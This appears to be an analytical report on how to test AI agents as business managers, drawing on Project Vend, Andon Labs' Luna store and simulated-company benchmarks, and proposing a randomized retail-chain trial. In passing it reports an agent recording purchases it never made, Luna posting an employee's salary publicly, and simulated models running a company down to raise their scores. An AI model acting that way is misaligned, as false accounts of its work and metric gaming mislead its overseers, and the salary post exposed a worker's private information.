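Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Seymour, its AI chief executive. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius, the AI shopkeeper, and shared many of its weaknesses, so it was a poor check on them. But Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions at the same time, so nobody can isolate Seymour's effect. To measure it, Anthropic would have needed several similar shops, some with Seymour and some without. Researchers who study human chief executives also struggle to isolate their effect, but Anthropic could have copied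 Claudius to run the comparison.

Andon Labs, which had worked with Anthropic on the office shop, opened a public one in San Francisco in April 2026. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. Five months later it had a little over $60,000 left and had taken in about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026).

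The shop's real losses are probably larger. Luna's balance and revenue imply it had spent about $60,000. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and etailment puts the cost of the AI model at about $20,000. That would leave $2,500 for stock, fittings and several months' wages, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the bills separately.

Luna made some plainly bad decisions, such as charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. But the experiment also handicaps the shop. In Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), a reporter describes having to order a soft drink from Luna by telephone, although a clerk was standing at the counter. Revenue of about $4,000 a month doesn't cover the rent, and without a similar human-run shop to compare, we can't tell how much of the loss Luna's decisions caused.

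Andon Labs has also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported success about two weeks after the café opened, when many customers may have come out of curiosity.

Petersson is more confident about the office vending machine. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that he didn't think humans could do much better. That fits poorly with his own company's estimate of what a good strategy would earn in the simulation, though the real machine may offer fewer ways to improve. He accepts that simpler businesses suit the agents best. In an easier test than a chief executive's inbox would be, about 25 Fortune journalists sent requests to another Andon Labs agent, which lost track of several orders and recorded purchases that it hadn't made.

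### Managing people

*The rise of the bot boss* (2026), from the University of Colorado Boulder, describes how companies already use software to monitor and evaluate employees. Luna has a wider job, which includes hiring people, planning their shifts and dealing with their problems.

Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reports that Luna, the AI manager, approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop. Luna responded to 27 late arrivals with some version of "no worries". One employee called it the most lenient boss she had ever had, but said she had to "boss the boss" because it forgot things. Luna also posted an employee's salary in a public channel.

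In August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the worker was still suitable. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson thought a human boss would have acted much sooner. The Next Web mentions months of progressive warnings before the dismissal, but etailment reports that the worker's 27 late arrivals led to none.

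The people around Luna also make it look more capable than it is. According to etailment, Andon Labs stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law. A clerk quoted by Slashdot sometimes ignores an instruction to check the back room because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. He calls Luna a "decent manager" but says it is "almost like I'm running the store". If employees correct a manager's mistakes, the shop's results partly reflect the employees' judgment.

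Luna is a single case with nothing to compare it to. Researchers could run a controlled experiment fairly cheaply by reversing the roles in the hidden-profile test. A model would lead groups of people through the puzzles, and the scores of the 249 human leaders would serve as the baseline.

| Test | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, software company | A tuned program | Three of 16 models made money in their best run; none beat the program | Rewards running the company down before day 500 |
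| Dai and colleagues, moving capital | Other models | Best overall score 73.9 | Scores the plan, not what happens to the company |
| Vending-Bench 2, simulated year | Estimated $63,000 from a good strategy | Models earn a small fraction of this | No human group earned the comparison figure |
| 2024 carmaker simulation | Students and bank executives | GPT-4o ahead on most measures but dismissed sooner | Players weren't chief executives of carmakers |
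| Project Vend, second phase | The same shop earlier | Few weeks with a loss | Many changes at once |
| Andon Market | None | About $40,000 of the budget gone in five months | One shop, with a lot of human help |

### Persuasion and forecasting

Researchers can also test a leader's abilities, such as persuasion, separately. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

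However, a chief executive has to persuade the same people for years, including some who remember a broken promise, while a canvasser typically meets a stranger once. The executive must also first decide what is worth asking of people, which the canvasser already knows. Leaders also have to resist persuasion. Claudius's worst losses came from customers who talked it into bad deals, and a model's success at persuading others doesn't show that it would refuse such deals.

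Chen and colleagues tested forecasting inside their simulation by asking models to predict the company's cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than three models that went bankrupt in every attempt. Good forecasting may have helped the two survive, although Opus 4.8 still went bankrupt in one attempt. The comparison involves only five models, and the better forecasters were also better at finding the most effective advertising and probably at much else.

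A forecasting test also supplies the question. In a company, somebody has to notice that a supplier's finances are worrying before anybody can forecast whether the supplier will fail. The forecast is useful only if it reaches the person who buys the parts and that person acts on it. A system could do well on every separate test and still fail at the job because it used the right ability too late or on the wrong problem.

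### What a test of ability leaves out

Leaders need the right to give orders, and skill alone doesn't provide it. Project Vend demonstrated this by accident. During a vote on what to call the AI chief executive, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius then announced that Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive. Anthropic's staff intervened and gave the post back to the AI, Seymour Cash, which kept it because Anthropic wanted it there, regardless of its abilities.

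On one view, this kind of authority shouldn't count toward a capability level, because it depends on what other people decide. A model doesn't become more capable when a board appoints it. Morris and colleagues keep autonomy on a separate scale for much the same reason. Altman's claim also fits this view, since he described what superintelligence would be "capable of", and a system could have that ability even if no company appointed it.

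The opposing view is that nobody leads without authority and followers. A general whose soldiers ignore every order isn't commanding an army, however good the plan is. If testers hand a model control of a company, they skip the years in which a human executive earns the trust of colleagues and a board. Patel's argument that power comes mainly from authority and trust supports this view.

The first view seems right about formal authority, because testers can give a person and a model the same powers and compare how each uses them. Acceptance by followers is harder to classify. It partly reflects ability, because a good manager earns some of it, but employees may also reject a machine that manages them well. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that some workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting", while Luna's own staff quoted elsewhere were fairly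 positive. Researchers could separate the effect of a manager's ability from employees' reactions to being managed by a machine if every manager, human or AI, communicated only in writing and the staff agreed beforehand not to be told which kind they had.

Accountability depends on what other people can do to a leader, not on the leader's abilities. Shareholders can sue a human chief executive, a board can dismiss one, and a court can sometimes send one to prison. These threats give other people some protection against a careless or dishonest leader. An owner can switch off a model, but a person or company has to pay for any damage it causes. Andon Labs legally employs everyone who works at Luna's shop and guarantees their pay, so their wages don't depend on Luna's judgement. The Next Web points out that the harder question about liability will arise when no person or company is responsible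 for the agent.

Choosing aims is partly an ability, but it is the hardest part of a leader's work to score. Chen and colleagues told their models to finish with as much cash as possible, and Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit. Boards also give human executives aims, but usually let them decide how much profit to give up for other things, such as staff welfare. When Luna let the shop close so that employees could have time off, it was failing at its assigned aim. The same decision might be reasonable for a manager who also had to keep the staff happy. Petersson likes Luna's friendliness, but etailment reports him saying that more ruthless models made more money in tests. Whoever chooses the outcomes for a leader benchmark therefore also decides how much ruthlessness it will reward.

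### A specification for a leader benchmark

A retail chain would be a good place to test AI managers properly, because it has many similar branches and already measures their performance. The chain would randomly assign each branch an AI or a human manager. Otherwise, its executives would probably give the AI the branches that looked easiest to run.

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
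| Role | Manager of an existing branch with 5 to 15 staff |
| Comparison leaders | Managers with at least three years' experience, appointed in the usual way |
| Outcomes | Profit after all costs; staff turnover, complaints and legal breaches reported separately |
| Duration | Two years in charge, then six months under a new human manager |
| Resources | Equal budgets and access to advice; all outside help recorded and charged |
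| Authority | Equal powers to spend, hire and dismiss; the same overseer can veto illegal or dangerous decisions in both groups |
| Number of trials | About 390 branches in each group |

The extra six months would catch managers who improved their results by running down the stock or driving away customers, as some models did in the software company. Outside help should be charged for because Luna's balance would look much worse if Luna had to pay for the hours people spent correcting it. The chain would also have to decide whether developers may update the model during the two years. Allowing updates would mean testing a service that keeps changing, but without them the test will probably end with a model that nobody uses any more.

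The number of branches depends on how small a difference the test must detect. For two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of branches in each group, and d is the difference between the groups' average profits in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when the groups don't differ. The 0.84 sets the test's power, which is its chance of detecting a difference of size d if there is one, at 80 per cent. If d is 0.2, each group needs 392 branches.

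A difference of 0.2 standard deviations in profit can reflect a large difference in managerial skill, because much of a branch's profit depends on its location, the local economy and luck. Suppose managers account for 10 per cent of the variation in profit. One standard deviation of managerial skill then changes profit by 0.32 standard deviations, the square root of 0.1. An AI system that raised profit by 0.2 standard deviations would be about as good as a manager at the 74th percentile. One as good as a manager at the 90th percentile would raise profit by about 0.4, and the chain could detect that with roughly 100 branches in each group. Researchers therefore need an estimate of the leader effect to convert the test's result into a capability level.

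The existing tests are far too small to detect differences of this size. With three runs per model, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 2.3 standard deviations, and correcting for the small sample would increase it.

The chain could use fewer branches if it adjusted for each branch's profit before the test. If that profit correlates at 0.7 with profit during the test, the adjustment removes 49 per cent of the unexplained variation, and about 200 branches in each group would be enough. If the chain only wants to show that the AI system is no worse than its managers, it must decide beforehand how much worse would still be acceptable. Failing to find a difference in a small test doesn't show that the two are equal.

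Adding more branches wouldn't protect against every error, because the human group would contain hundreds of different managers while the AI group would contain copies of one model. If that model misread a tax rule, it might do so in every branch. A good average over two ordinary years also wouldn't show how the copies would react to an unfamiliar shock.

This design can't test Altman's claim about major companies. Two groups of 390 would require 780 companies, more than there are in the Fortune 500, and each board would have to accept a randomly assigned leader. Researchers could get enough trials more easily with simulations. Claude Fable 5's best run in the simulated software company cost about $265, so 390 runs would cost a little over $100,000. Researchers would also have to vary the simulated market and recruit human executives to play. They could ask the chain's human managers to play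 too, and compare their scores with their branches' profits to find out whether success in the simulation predicts success in a real business.
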